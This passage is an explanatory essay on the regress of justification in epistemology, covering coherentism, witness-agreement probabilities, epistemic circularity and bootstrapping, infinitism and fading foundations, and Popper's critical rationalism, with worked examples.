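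On Wittgenstein's account, the surveyor's general trust in memory stays fixed, though she can check this particular memory against her notebook. Her colleague relies on the same hinge, because he has to remember what the horoscope said. Nobody could distrust memory altogether and carry on investigating, but someone could add horoscopes to the things they never question. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". The surveyor could still point out that the oracle's predictions fail, but this would persuade only people who are willing to count the failures.

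## Can beliefs justify one another in a circle?

Coherentists think that beliefs are justified by supporting one another. If the surveyor's notebook supports her memory of a reading and her memory supports the notebook, perhaps her reasons don't have to stop at either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentists are a minority among epistemologists, although many moral philosophers take a coherentist view of moral beliefs. Most coherentists today accept a correspondence theory of truth or take truth for granted, rather than thinking that truth is coherence.

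### Circles and webs

Some circles are plainly worthless. Suppose the surveyor says that the bridge is 312 metres long because her tape read 312, that the tape is accurate because it gave the right length, and that this was the right length because the bridge is 312 metres long. Anyone who doubted the length still has no reason to believe it. If the tape had read 500, she could have argued just as well for 500 metres. People can build a large circle around any claim too, although some coherentists have suggested that a circle is harmless if it is large enough.

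Laurence BonJour gave a better answer in 1985, before he became a foundationalist. He denied that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. In his view, a system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to such a system. The encyclopedia illustrates coherence with four beliefs: that Moe is wincing, squealing, yelling "that hurts", and in pain. No three entail the fourth, but Moe's pain would explain the rest. By contrast, "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "Tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent but unrelated.

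BonJour required a coherent system to be consistent. He thought its coherence grows with the number and strength of the connections between its beliefs, and shrinks if the system splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. He didn't explain how to weigh these features against one another. Counting connections also favours large systems, which have more beliefs to connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that a belief can belong to a very coherent system without fitting it. For example, a surveyor with thousands of well-connected beliefs might also have an unrelated hunch that the bridge will fall down on a Tuesday. To be justified, a belief therefore has to cohere with the system as well as belong to it.

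Critics say that BonJour has only moved the circle, because a system is coherent only if its beliefs support one another in loops. Coherentists reply, correctly, that mutual support is different from assuming what one wants to prove. In probability theory, whenever one claim makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely. If Moe's wincing makes it more likely that he is in pain, then his being in pain makes it more likely that he is wincing. But two claims can support each other in this way and both be false.

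### A web with no contact with the world

Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should show anything about the rest of the world. Suppose the surveyor hits her head and wakes up with an orderly set of beliefs about the length, engineer and opening ceremony of a bridge that doesn't exist. These beliefs might be as coherent as her old ones. If coherence is enough for justification, they would then be equally justified, even though no bridge helped produce them. Philosophers call this the *isolation objection*.

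A related objection is that for every coherent system there are others, equally coherent, that contradict it. Russell made a similar objection to the coherence theory of truth. It is less damaging to a coherence theory of justification, because two people can be justified in believing contradictory things, even though those things can't both be true. But if most of the possible coherent systems are largely false, it is hard to see how coherence could be a sign of truth. BonJour couldn't dismiss this problem, since he held that whatever justifies a belief must make it likely to be true.

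BonJour's answer relied on what he called *cognitively spontaneous* beliefs, which arise involuntarily and without inference. The surveyor looks up at the bridge and finds herself believing that there is a red light on it. She can justify this belief from within her system of beliefs, on the grounds that it arose spontaneously and that spontaneous beliefs of this kind tend to be true. BonJour also required any system with justified beliefs about the world to include the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true.

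This gives the world a way to affect the system, but it doesn't exclude the surveyor with the head injury. She may have vivid hallucinations of her bridge and believe that such experiences can be trusted. BonJour needed a reason to think spontaneous beliefs are probably true if they keep agreeing with one another. He found one in an example about witnesses.

### Ten suspects and two witnesses

C. I. Lewis thought that foundations have to be certain, but also that agreement could make a weakly supported belief highly probable. In 1946 he imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so false witnesses would rarely tell the same one by chance.

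Suppose a detective has ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, and gives each a probability of 0.1. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the other nine suspects at random. If John is guilty, the chance that the witness names him is 0.5. If John is innocent, the witness makes a mistake half the time, or picks the real culprit, and the chance of the witness naming John in particular is 0.5 ÷ 9, or 1/18. After one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty is

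(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/18) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5.

If a second witness of the same quality independently names John, each chance applies twice:

(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1/18 × 1/18) ≈ 0.025 / 0.0278 = 0.9.

Two witnesses who are each wrong half the time can therefore make the detective 90 per cent sure. But this depends on what the witnesses are like. If each just picks one of the ten suspects at random, each names John with probability 0.1 whether or not he is guilty, and the result is

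(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1.

If the second witness copies the first, the second report is certain to match the first, whoever is guilty. The calculation becomes (0.1 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/18 × 1), which is still 0.5. The table shows other cases.

| Who names John | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|
| One witness who is right half the time | 0.5 |
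| Two such witnesses, independently | 0.9 |
| Three such witnesses, independently | 0.99 |
| Two, if the second always copies the first | 0.5 |
| Two, if the second copies half the time | 0.59 |
| Two who pick suspects at random | 0.1 |
| Two who each name the real culprit only one time in twenty | 0.02 |

In the last row, the witnesses tend to protect the culprit, so their agreement helps to clear John.

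Lewis thought each witness needs at least a little credibility before agreement can help. BonJour thought Lewis's own example showed otherwise, and that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". In 1997 Michael Huemer argued that Lewis was right, and in 2002 Erik Olsson gave a more general proof. If a report leaves the probability of John's guilt unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make it whether John is guilty or innocent. If the witnesses are independent, in the sense that only John's guilt or innocence links their reports, the pair of reports is also equally likely either way. So two such reports, or even a hundred, provide no evidence about John's guilt.

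This proof depends on a strong kind of independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis used a weaker kind, under which reports that are no evidence individually can be evidence together. Suppose the detective knows that the two witnesses were either both at the scene or both somewhere else, and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that they were at the scene. If they were there, both name the culprit. If not, each separately picks one of the nine innocent people. One report naming John leaves his probability of guilt at 0.1, but two raise it to 0.5, even though neither witness influenced the other.

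So BonJour was partly right, but this doesn't answer the isolation objection. If mistaken witnesses always picked the *same* innocent person, two reports naming John would leave the probability at 0.1. The surveyor's hallucinations would likewise agree with one another even if there were no bridge. Agreement is evidence of truth only if false reports are less likely to agree than true ones. The detective also has to know what the witnesses said, and a foundationalist can reasonably ask how a coherentist accounts for that knowledge.

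Many philosophers who emphasise coherence therefore give observations some credibility of their own. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence does this, which makes it a weak form of foundationalism. Susan Haack compares justified belief to a crossword, where an entry gets support both from its clue and from the entries that cross it. Someone who ignored the clues could fill the whole grid with words that fit together but are wrong.

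### More coherent but less likely

Even if every report has some credibility, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued for this in 1994. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the first two, but all three can't be more probable than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this argument leaves out the evidence for the claims. The probability of the first two claims should be calculated given Jane's and Carl's reports, and the probability of all three given Rick's report as well. The larger set can then be more probable than the smaller one.

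This reply left open whether more coherence always means more probability when the comparison is fair. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that it doesn't. They assumed conditions that favour coherence: the reports are independent, each is at least somewhat credible, and the reports in the two sets are equally credible. They also assumed that a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it. Philosophers have proposed many measures of coherence, but no measure with this feature guarantees that the more coherent set is more probable, even under these conditions.

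A made-up example illustrates Bovens and Hartmann's method. Sets A and B each contain three claims, and a different witness reports each claim. Before any witness reports, the chances are as follows.

| | All true | Exactly one false | Exactly two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If each witness is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the reports raise the probability that all the claims are true to 0.85 for set A and 0.82 for set B. Witnesses this reliable rarely make two mistakes, so the result depends mostly on the chance that exactly one claim is false, which is lower for A. If each witness is only 1.25 times as likely to report a claim when it is true, the order reverses, with 0.15 for A and 0.16 for B. A measure of coherence must rank the sets the same way in both cases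 because the claims are the same, so whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true at one of the two levels of reliability.

Olsson used two witnesses who say the same thing. Suppose both name John, and each either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random. If each witness has a 1 in 10 chance of knowing, the probability that John is guilty is 0.60 with two suspects and 0.33 with ten. If the chance is 1 in 2, the figures are 0.90 and 0.93. A measure might count agreement on one of ten suspects as more coherent than agreement on one of two, because it is more striking. The first pair of figures is then a counterexample to the claim that greater coherence makes truth more likely. If the measure counts it as less coherent, the second pair is a counterexample. The only measures Olsson's theorem does not rule out are those that give total agreement the same score whatever the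 probabilities are.

Coherentists have answered in several ways:

- Igor Douven, Wouter Meijs and others object that the comparisons aren't fair enough. Olsson's cases start with different probabilities of guilt, for example. But Bovens and Hartmann keep the starting probability fixed, and holding still more fixed risks making coherence a sign of truth by definition.
- Huemer now rejects the usual definition of independence, and doubts that coherence depends only on the claims themselves. The second doubt is costly, since coherence was supposed to be a matter of how claims fit together.
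- Lydia McGrew looks at how a body of evidence fits together in support of some further hypothesis, instead of asking whether the reported claims are all true.
- Staffan Angere accepts the theorems but used computer simulations to argue that, on almost all the well-known measures, higher coherence goes with higher probability in *most* cases.

Angere's answer seems the most useful, although what holds in "most" cases depends on which cases a simulation includes. The theorems refute a universal law, which a detective doesn't need. They also don't rule out the more modest use of coherence to catch mistakes. If one witness says that John acted alone and another says that Mary did, the detective knows that at least one of them is wrong.

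### Looking to see whether eyesight works

A coherent system of beliefs will normally include the belief that eyesight is reliable. William Alston doubted that anyone could support this belief without using their eyes. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he imagined somebody who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious way to check is to look. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. A very advanced science of ecology might predict where goldfinches will be, as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it, but ecologists would have to base their science on observations. People also point out that relying on the senses leads to successful predictions, but somebody has to observe that the predictions came true.

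Alston called an argument *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. He thought it very likely that every argument for trusting the senses is circular in this way, though he didn't claim to have proved it.

In the simplest such argument, someone lists many beliefs that people formed by looking, reports that nearly all of them were true, and concludes that eyesight is reliable. Unlike the surveyor's worthless circle, this argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises. People who use it trust their eyes, but they don't need the premise that their eyes are trustworthy. Alston concluded that the argument can justify its conclusion, provided that seeing something can justify a belief without a prior reason to trust eyesight. Pryor and the process reliabilists both accept this condition. The argument still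 wouldn't persuade someone who really distrusted their senses, because that person wouldn't accept the premises.

Alston later admitted that this isn't very satisfying. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his remark that one can say the same of gazing into a crystal ball, because if it is reliable, its record will show that it is. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest.

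### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a case that makes this kind of circularity look much worse. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She believes whatever it reads, but has no evidence about whether it is reliable. One day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full". (She can see that it does.)
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

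She does the same with many other readings and concludes that the gauge is always right. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It seems absurd because she has never checked the gauge against anything else, such as a dipstick in the tank.

According to process reliabilism, though, each step is legitimate. Her eyesight is reliable, so her belief about the reading is justified. The gauge is reliable, so her belief about the tank is justified too. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction from many cases, which are also reliable. So reliabilists seem committed to saying that Roxanne has justified her belief that the gauge is reliable just by looking at it. They can't simply blame the induction because, as Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a single reading would be enough to show that the gauge was always right if she knew in advance that it was either always right or always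 wrong.

Titelbaum argues that bootstrapping is wrong because it allows a *no-lose investigation*, one that might support a claim but could never count against it. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will find the gauge right every time. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his real conquests if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear love stories either way, so they shouldn't settle the matter even if they are true.

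This diagnosis seems right, and it doesn't count against every epistemically circular argument. A second look at the goldfinch might show that it was a sparrow, and people do discover by looking that they need glasses. Such checks rely on eyesight but can still reveal its errors, though not an error that affected every look in the same way.

Bootstrapping is a problem for other theories too. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. That includes Pryor's view of experience. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, hopes to solve other problems for reliabilism by combining it with the view that justification depends on evidence. This wouldn't by itself stop Roxanne from bootstrapping, because she could treat each reading as evidence about the tank. Coherentism doesn't stop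 her either, as James van Cleve observed. Her beliefs about the readings, the tank and the gauge fit together very well, and the only difference for a coherentist is that they all become justified at once.

A theory could block Roxanne's reasoning by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But if that requirement applied to every source, it would lead to the problem of the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports that philosophers are still looking for a principled way to forbid her reasoning without ending in scepticism.

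### Can reasoning examine itself?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what to do when the question "Why do you believe that?" reaches one's most basic methods, such as induction, which means predicting that the future will resemble the past. He relies on induction because it has usually worked, which is itself an inductive reason. He thought people should keep questioning induction rather than treat it as a stopping point, and should use the best reasoning they have to do so, because the only alternative is to use worse reasoning.

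Yudkowsky thought that this differs from ordinary circular argument. A sheet of paper might read "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". The first claim implies that both are true, but there is no plausible account of how believing the sheet could lead anyone to the real mass of a helium atom. There is such an account for human reasoning, because brains that were very bad at prediction would have died out, so it is no great coincidence that the surviving ones are fairly good at it.

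The obvious objection, which Yudkowsky raised himself, is that bad methods can also endorse themselves. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. An inductive reasoner who starts with no idea of the proportion of red balls gives the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. A counter-inductive reasoner, who thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again, might say 7/11. That answer is right if the urn started with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts any back, because seven of the remaining eleven are then red. But someone who reasoned this way about everything would constantly be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines counter-inductive reasoners defending their method on the grounds that it has never worked before, which by their own reasoning makes it more likely to work next time.

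By their own standards this is a good reason, since they expect a method that has always failed to succeed next time. The story about evolution won't change their minds, because they can agree that reasoners like them have always died out and conclude that such reasoners are about to flourish. Titelbaum's test doesn't exclude their method either, because the method could count against itself. If their predictions started coming true, they would expect later ones to fail.

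Yudkowsky accepted that he had no argument that would persuade a mind with no sensible starting habits. His advice to examine one's own methods is still hard to fault for people who already reason reasonably well, since doing so can uncover mistakes. But it doesn't answer a sceptic who asks why past success should count in a method's favour, because every reason he gives already assumes that it should.

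## Can a chain of reasons without end justify anything?

*Infinitism* is the one way left to resist the trilemma for anyone who distrusts both circular reasoning and stopping points. It holds that a belief is justified only if an endless, non-repeating series of reasons is available for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, Aristotle's objections seemed so powerful that later philosophers, with the possible exception of Peirce, dismissed or ignored the view. The American philosopher Peter Klein began to defend it in 1998.

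### No circles and no arbitrary stops

Two principles lead Klein to infinitism:

- *Avoid circles*: a belief can't be one of the reasons for itself.
- *Avoid arbitrary stops*: every reason needs a further reason.

If both principles are right, a justified belief needs a supply of reasons that never repeats and never runs out. In *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (2007), Klein defends the second principle with a conversation between Fred, a foundationalist, and Sally, a sceptic. Fred gives reasons until he reaches a belief he calls basic. Sally asks whether basic beliefs are likely to be true. If Fred says they are no more likely to be true than false, it is irresponsible of him to base other beliefs on this one. If he says yes, he has given a further reason, so his reasons didn't end with the basic belief. Klein also imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who counts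 any belief acquired on a Wednesday as basic. Everyone finds this silly because nobody thinks that beliefs acquired on Wednesdays are especially likely to be true.

BonJour had used much the same argument against basic beliefs when he was a coherentist. Klein uses it against coherentists too, since Sally can ask them whether beliefs that belong to a coherent system are likely to be true.

The conversation shows that Fred can give another reason when asked, but not that his belief was unjustified until then or depended on that reason. Klein partly concedes this. He allows that dogs and small children know things without reasons, and that adults usually do too. His claim concerns only a more demanding kind of knowledge, which people get by examining their beliefs to see which are worth keeping. That makes infinitism easier to believe, but it also lets Pryor and the reliabilists say that ordinary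 beliefs can be justified without endless reasons.

Poston (2014), in *Finite Reasons Without Foundations*, argues that someone who accepts both principles can avoid the regress if what counts as a reason for what depends on context. One of Klein's examples suggests how this might work. "Jones owns a Ford" is a good reason when the question is whether Jones owns a car, but "Jones owns a car" can be part of the case for a Ford when the question is what make of car Jones owns. Perhaps a person with a limited stock of beliefs could answer every challenge in this way without arguing in a circle on any one occasion. A sceptic would still object that the stock as a whole supports itself only in a circle.

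### Finite minds

Aristotle wrote that "one cannot traverse an infinite series". A surveyor who had to give endless reasons for believing that a bridge is 312 metres long could not finish in her lifetime.

Klein answers that for propositional justification (having good enough reason to believe something), the endless reasons only have to be *available*. Money in a bank account is available to its owner even if she has forgotten about it. Someone who can't remember why she believes that Helena is the capital of Montana may still have a reason available, if she would look it up in an almanac when it mattered. For doxastic justification (believing something properly), a person has to go through some of the reasons, but only as many as the situation requires. An engineer ordering cable might want two or three reasons for the surveyor's figure, and a court might want ten. The person could always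 go further, so for Klein doxastic justification is never complete.

This answers Aristotle, but showing that the endless reasons exist is much harder. The surveyor's readiness to answer the next question doesn't mean she will always have a new answer. After her tape, its maker, the laboratory and the national institute, she might soon start repeating herself. Klein says she can know that an endless chain of reasons exists if there is one and she is justified in believing so. But nobody has produced a convincing example for an ordinary belief, and if there are no such chains, infinitism implies the sceptic is right.

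### An endless chain for each side

Anyone can invent an endless chain of reasons that is worthless. Someone who has not measured the bridge could say that it is longer than 311 metres because it is longer than 311.5, that it is longer than 311.5 because it is longer than 311.75, and so on, halving the distance to 312 each time. Each claim entails the one before it, and none repeats. But a rival who has not measured the bridge either could say that it is not longer than 311 metres because it is shorter than 310.5, that it is shorter than 310.5 because it is shorter than 310.25, and so on towards 310.

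John Post gave a recipe in 1980 that works for any claim at all. Let P be the claim and Q any other statement.

1. "Q, and if Q then P" entails P.
2. "R, and if R then line 1" entails line 1.
3. "S, and if S then line 2" entails line 2, and so on without end.

We can construct an endless chain of reasons for any claim P, and replacing P with "not P" gives an endless chain for its denial. If an endless chain were enough to justify a claim, every claim and its denial would be justified.

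Klein replies that an endless chain is necessary for justification but not sufficient, because its members must also be available as reasons. The surveyor has no respectable way of coming to believe that the bridge is shorter than 310.25 metres, so the rival's chain is not available to her. This excludes the bad chain, but Andrew Cling objects that whatever separates good endless chains from bad ones might be enough to justify beliefs without an endless chain. Here the difference is that the surveyor has used a tape measure, and a foundationalist would say that her chain can stop at that measurement.

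### Passing justification along

R. J. Hankinson, writing about Sextus, compared an endless chain of reasons to an endless train in which each carriage moves because the one in front pulls it. He thought we would still want to know why the train moves at all. Carl Ginet and Jonathan Dancy have made the same complaint. If B justifies A, this shows only that A is justified if B is. Adding C as a reason for B shows only that A is justified if C is. However long the chain gets, A's justification remains conditional.

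Klein replies that this objection treats justification like property, which someone must own before passing it on. He thinks justification emerges instead from the whole series of reasons, much as BonJour once thought it emerged from a coherent system. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) complain that "emergence" is little more than a name without an account of the mechanism, and they offer an account based on probability.

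### Barbara's ancestors

C. I. Lewis argued that an endless chain of merely probable claims is absurd. He thought that if A depends on B, B on C, and so on, we must multiply their probabilities. With a probability of 0.9 at each link, the product is 0.81 after two links and 0.35 after ten, and an endless chain reduces it to zero.

Hans Reichenbach, who argued with Lewis about this from 1930 until the early 1950s, pointed out that the multiplication ignores the possibility that A might be true even if B is false. Russell had made the same mistake in a 1948 book, and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis still doubted that an endless series could converge to anything except zero, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without doing so.

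Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof. Their main example is a bacterium called Barbara. Each bacterium has one parent. Suppose that experiments show that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it, and 0.04 if its mother lacks it. Let p₀ be the probability that Barbara has the trait, p₁ the probability that her mother has it, p₂ the probability that her grandmother has it, and so on. Then

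p₀ = 0.99 × p₁ + 0.04 × (1 − p₁) = 0.04 + 0.95 × p₁.

The same rule gives p₁ = 0.04 + 0.95 × p₂. Putting this into the first equation gives

p₀ = 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.95² × p₂.

After n generations, the equation is

p₀ = 0.04 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.95ⁿ × pₙ.

The ancestor n generations back appears only in the last term. Changing her from certainly lacking the trait to certainly having it changes Barbara's probability by 0.95ⁿ. This is about 0.60 for an ancestor 10 generations back and 0.006 for one 100 generations back. In an endless chain the last term shrinks to nothing, which leaves only the sum in brackets. Call the endless sum S. Multiplying S by 0.95 gives the same sum without its first term, so S − 0.95 × S = 1, and S = 1/0.05 = 20. Therefore

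p₀ = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

The table shows how quickly the starting point stops mattering.

| Generations back to the ancestor | Barbara's probability if the ancestor lacks the trait | Barbara's probability if the ancestor has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| No first ancestor | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Real bacteria don't have an endless line of ancestors, but the effect already appears in long finite chains. In the last column, the probability falls towards 0.8 as the chain gets longer, so infinitists can't assume that adding reasons always makes a belief more probable.

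The result refutes Lewis's claim that an endless chain can't give anything a probability above zero. It also weakens Dancy's complaint that the justification always remains conditional. Each experimental figure is a conditional probability, either of having the trait if the mother has it or of having it if she lacks it, but together the figures give an unconditional probability of 0.8 that Barbara has the trait.

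The calculation doesn't work for every chain. If daughters always copied their mothers exactly, Barbara's probability would equal that of any ancestor, however distant, and an endless chain would leave it undetermined. The same is true of Post's chains, in which each claim entails the one before. The calculation also fails if the links approach exact copying fast enough. For example, if successive links multiply the starting point's influence by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, that influence never falls below one half.

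The finite-minds objection also loses some of its force. Someone who knows the conditional probabilities can stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough for her purposes. If the conditional probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45 instead of 0.99 and 0.04, the influence halves at every step, and five steps are enough to show that the probability lies between 0.87 and 0.91, whatever comes before them.

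Adam Podlaskowski and Joshua Smith object that calculating a probability is different from having a reason. They imagine Carl, who can do all the calculations but doesn't understand some of the claims involved. Carl's beliefs are surely not justified. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree, because they hold only that justification *requires* each reason to make the next claim more probable. They don't say what else it requires, so their result shows that an endless chain can determine a claim's probability, but not that it can justify a belief.

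### What supports the 0.99 and the 0.04?

Somebody who wanted to deny that Barbara has the trait could make up different figures. With 0.96 and 0.01, an endless chain gives her a probability of only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that nobody is free to choose the figures, because biologists find them by counting how many daughters have the trait. This distinguishes the chain from a fairy tale about inherited magic.

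But then the figures seem to serve as foundations. Durieux's description of such chains shows how. Of every hundred bacteria, we can think of 4 as having the trait whatever their mothers are like, 1 as lacking it whatever her mother is like, and 95 as copying their mothers. If we go back from Barbara, the first bacterium that didn't copy her mother is on average the twentieth, counting Barbara herself. Four in five of the bacteria that don't copy their mothers have the trait, which is where the 0.8 comes from. The number 0.95ⁿ is the chance that n bacteria in a row all copied their mothers. On this description, information enters the chain at every step, from the experiments, and none comes from an infinite depth.

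Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply, first, that a conditional probability differs from a traditional basic belief because it is only about what to expect if something else is the case. They don't object to a foundationalism that accepts this and recognises that the influence of foundations fades with distance. Second, they reply that people can question the conditional probabilities too. Each then becomes the first member of a new chain, so the single chain grows into a network, and they argue that the influence of its distant parts still fades.

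The first reply is fair, but it makes their disagreement with modest foundationalists quite small. The second doesn't remove the difficulty, because calculating a probability for the 0.99 requires further conditional probabilities, which also need support. Durieux concludes that if nothing at any depth has support of its own, the chain produces no knowledge. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that they are not trying to answer the sceptic, and their mathematics doesn't do so. A biologist who has counted a thousand daughters has a good reason to accept the 0.99, but that reason is a record of what she saw, and most foundationalists would accept that the justification can end there.

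## Can we give up justification and rely on criticism?

Popper and Albert accepted that every chain of reasons goes on for ever, circles back or stops arbitrarily. They concluded that people should stop asking for a sufficient reason for each belief and look for its mistakes instead. Popper called this approach *critical rationalism*.

### Bold guesses and severe tests

A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Popper therefore wanted scientists to propose theories that claim a lot and could easily turn out false, test them as hard as possible, and keep the survivors for the time being. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also wanted scientists not to rescue a refuted theory with excuses, but to replace it with whichever new theory is most open to refutation.

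Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, used Einstein's theory of gravity as his model. The theory implies that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars near its edge appear slightly shifted. During a total eclipse in 1919, British astronomers photographed such stars from Príncipe, off the African coast, and from Sobral in Brazil. Newton's theory implied a shift half as large as Einstein's, assuming gravity pulls on light as it does on matter.

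| | Shift at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|
| Einstein's prediction | 1.75 |
| Newtonian prediction | 0.87 |
| Príncipe | 1.61 |
| Sobral, smaller telescope | 1.98 |
| Sobral, larger telescope | 0.93 |

If the theory is true, the shift is 1.75 arcseconds, so a clearly different shift would have shown that the theory was false. A shift of about 1.75 doesn't show that it is true, because some other theory might imply the same figure. Popper was impressed that the prediction could have failed. He thought that the theories of the psychologists Freud and Adler couldn't fail in this way, since they could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one.

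### Criticising criticism

Popper at first admitted that he couldn't defend rationalism by argument, because arguments persuade only people who are already willing to listen. He called his own position an irrational faith in reason. His student W. W. Bartley thought this conceded too much, because a religious believer could reply that everybody starts from some commitment and that faith in scripture is no worse than faith in reason.

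Bartley's alternative, *pancritical rationalism*, is to hold every position open to criticism, including this one. The demand that people prove all their beliefs fails its own test, because nobody can prove that they should. Pancritical rationalism avoids this problem because people can hold it open to criticism without having to prove it. Havlík reports that Popper came to agree, and that Albert similarly treated the demand for sufficient reasons as a hypothesis to compare with its rivals. Popper and Bartley still fell out. According to Agassi (2012), in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, Bartley annoyed Popper by calling him a fideist, someone who bases belief on faith.

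John Watkins complained that Bartley couldn't lose: if nobody found a good objection to his view, it survived, and if somebody did, that proved it was open to criticism. But being open to criticism is only a minimum requirement, and a view that meets it can still be wrong.

John Post, who devised the recipe for endless chains, found a subtler problem. Let A be the claim that every position is open to criticism. A implies a second claim, B, that A is open to criticism. If somebody showed that B is false, they would also show that A is false, since A implies B. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising it, so B would be true. Nobody can therefore show that B is false. This seems to mean that B isn't open to criticism, which would make A false.

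The argument works only if "open to criticism" means that somebody could show the position to be false. Nobody should accept A in that sense, because nobody can show that 7 isn't prime. Bartley's view makes more sense as a policy of not protecting any position from objections, which people can follow even with claims that turn out to be irrefutable.

### Which results count?

A refutation needs a premise about what somebody observed. Popper called such premises basic statements and thought scientists accept them by decision. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles seem firm enough to carry the building, although the piles haven't reached solid ground.

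The larger telescope at Sobral shows why this is a problem. Its figure of 0.93 was close to the Newtonian prediction and, taken at face value, counted against Einstein. The astronomers gave it little weight because the star images were blurred, probably by a mirror that the Sun's heat had distorted. If accepting a result is just a decision, somebody else could accept 0.93 and declare Einstein refuted. But if the blurring was a good reason to distrust the figure, then reasons can make it more reasonable to accept one statement than another, and critical rationalists had hoped to do without that kind of support.

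Thornton (2007) argues in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis* that Popper implicitly made basic statements a matter of convention. Thornton thinks Popper should have gone on to accept Quine's holism, which holds that observations test whole groups of beliefs together and that scientists can choose which belief to give up.

Popper could reply that doubters are free to test again. Astronomers did so in 1979, when they remeasured the blurred plates with a modern machine and got about 1.55. The freedom to retest makes his stopping points much better than dogmas. But the new figure is an improvement only if the machine is more accurate than the old method, and anyone who says that it is needs a reason.

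### Reasons for believing

Suppose an engineer must choose between a formula for the strength of steel that has survived a century of tests and one that a colleague made up this morning. Nobody has refuted either. If surviving tests is a reason to trust the old formula, we seem to be relying on justification again. If it isn't, the engineer has no reason to prefer the old formula.

The philosopher David Miller holds that there can be reasons to reject a theory but never reasons to endorse one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would let people declare any unrefuted theory true, including a version of astrology cautious enough to avoid refutation. Dmytro Sepetyi argues that rationality essentially involves weighing reasons for and against the available options, which Miller's view rules out.

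Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, looks for a middle way by separating the act of believing from the thing believed. He argues that when we try and fail to refute a theory, it is reasonable to believe it for now, even though our failure doesn't show that the theory is true or even probable. The sceptic assumes that a reason for believing something must also be a reason for its truth. Musgrave rejects that assumption, so he can agree with the sceptic that nothing is certain but deny that every belief is unreasonable.

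He treats perception and testimony alike. Seeing an owl is a reason to believe there is an owl, unless one has reason to think otherwise. Children reasonably believe in Santa Claus because their parents tell them about him, although adults have no such excuse.

The distinction itself is sound. A large prize for believing that the number of stars is even would be a reason to believe it, but not evidence that it is true. Musgrave obviously doesn't have reasons like the prize in mind, but it is hard to say what else his reasons could be. *Reasons for Believing vs. Thing Believed* (2005) considers the suggestion that it is useful to believe our best theories because true beliefs are useful and these theories are roughly true. But a follower of Popper can't say this, since he denies that there is any reason to think our best theories are true.

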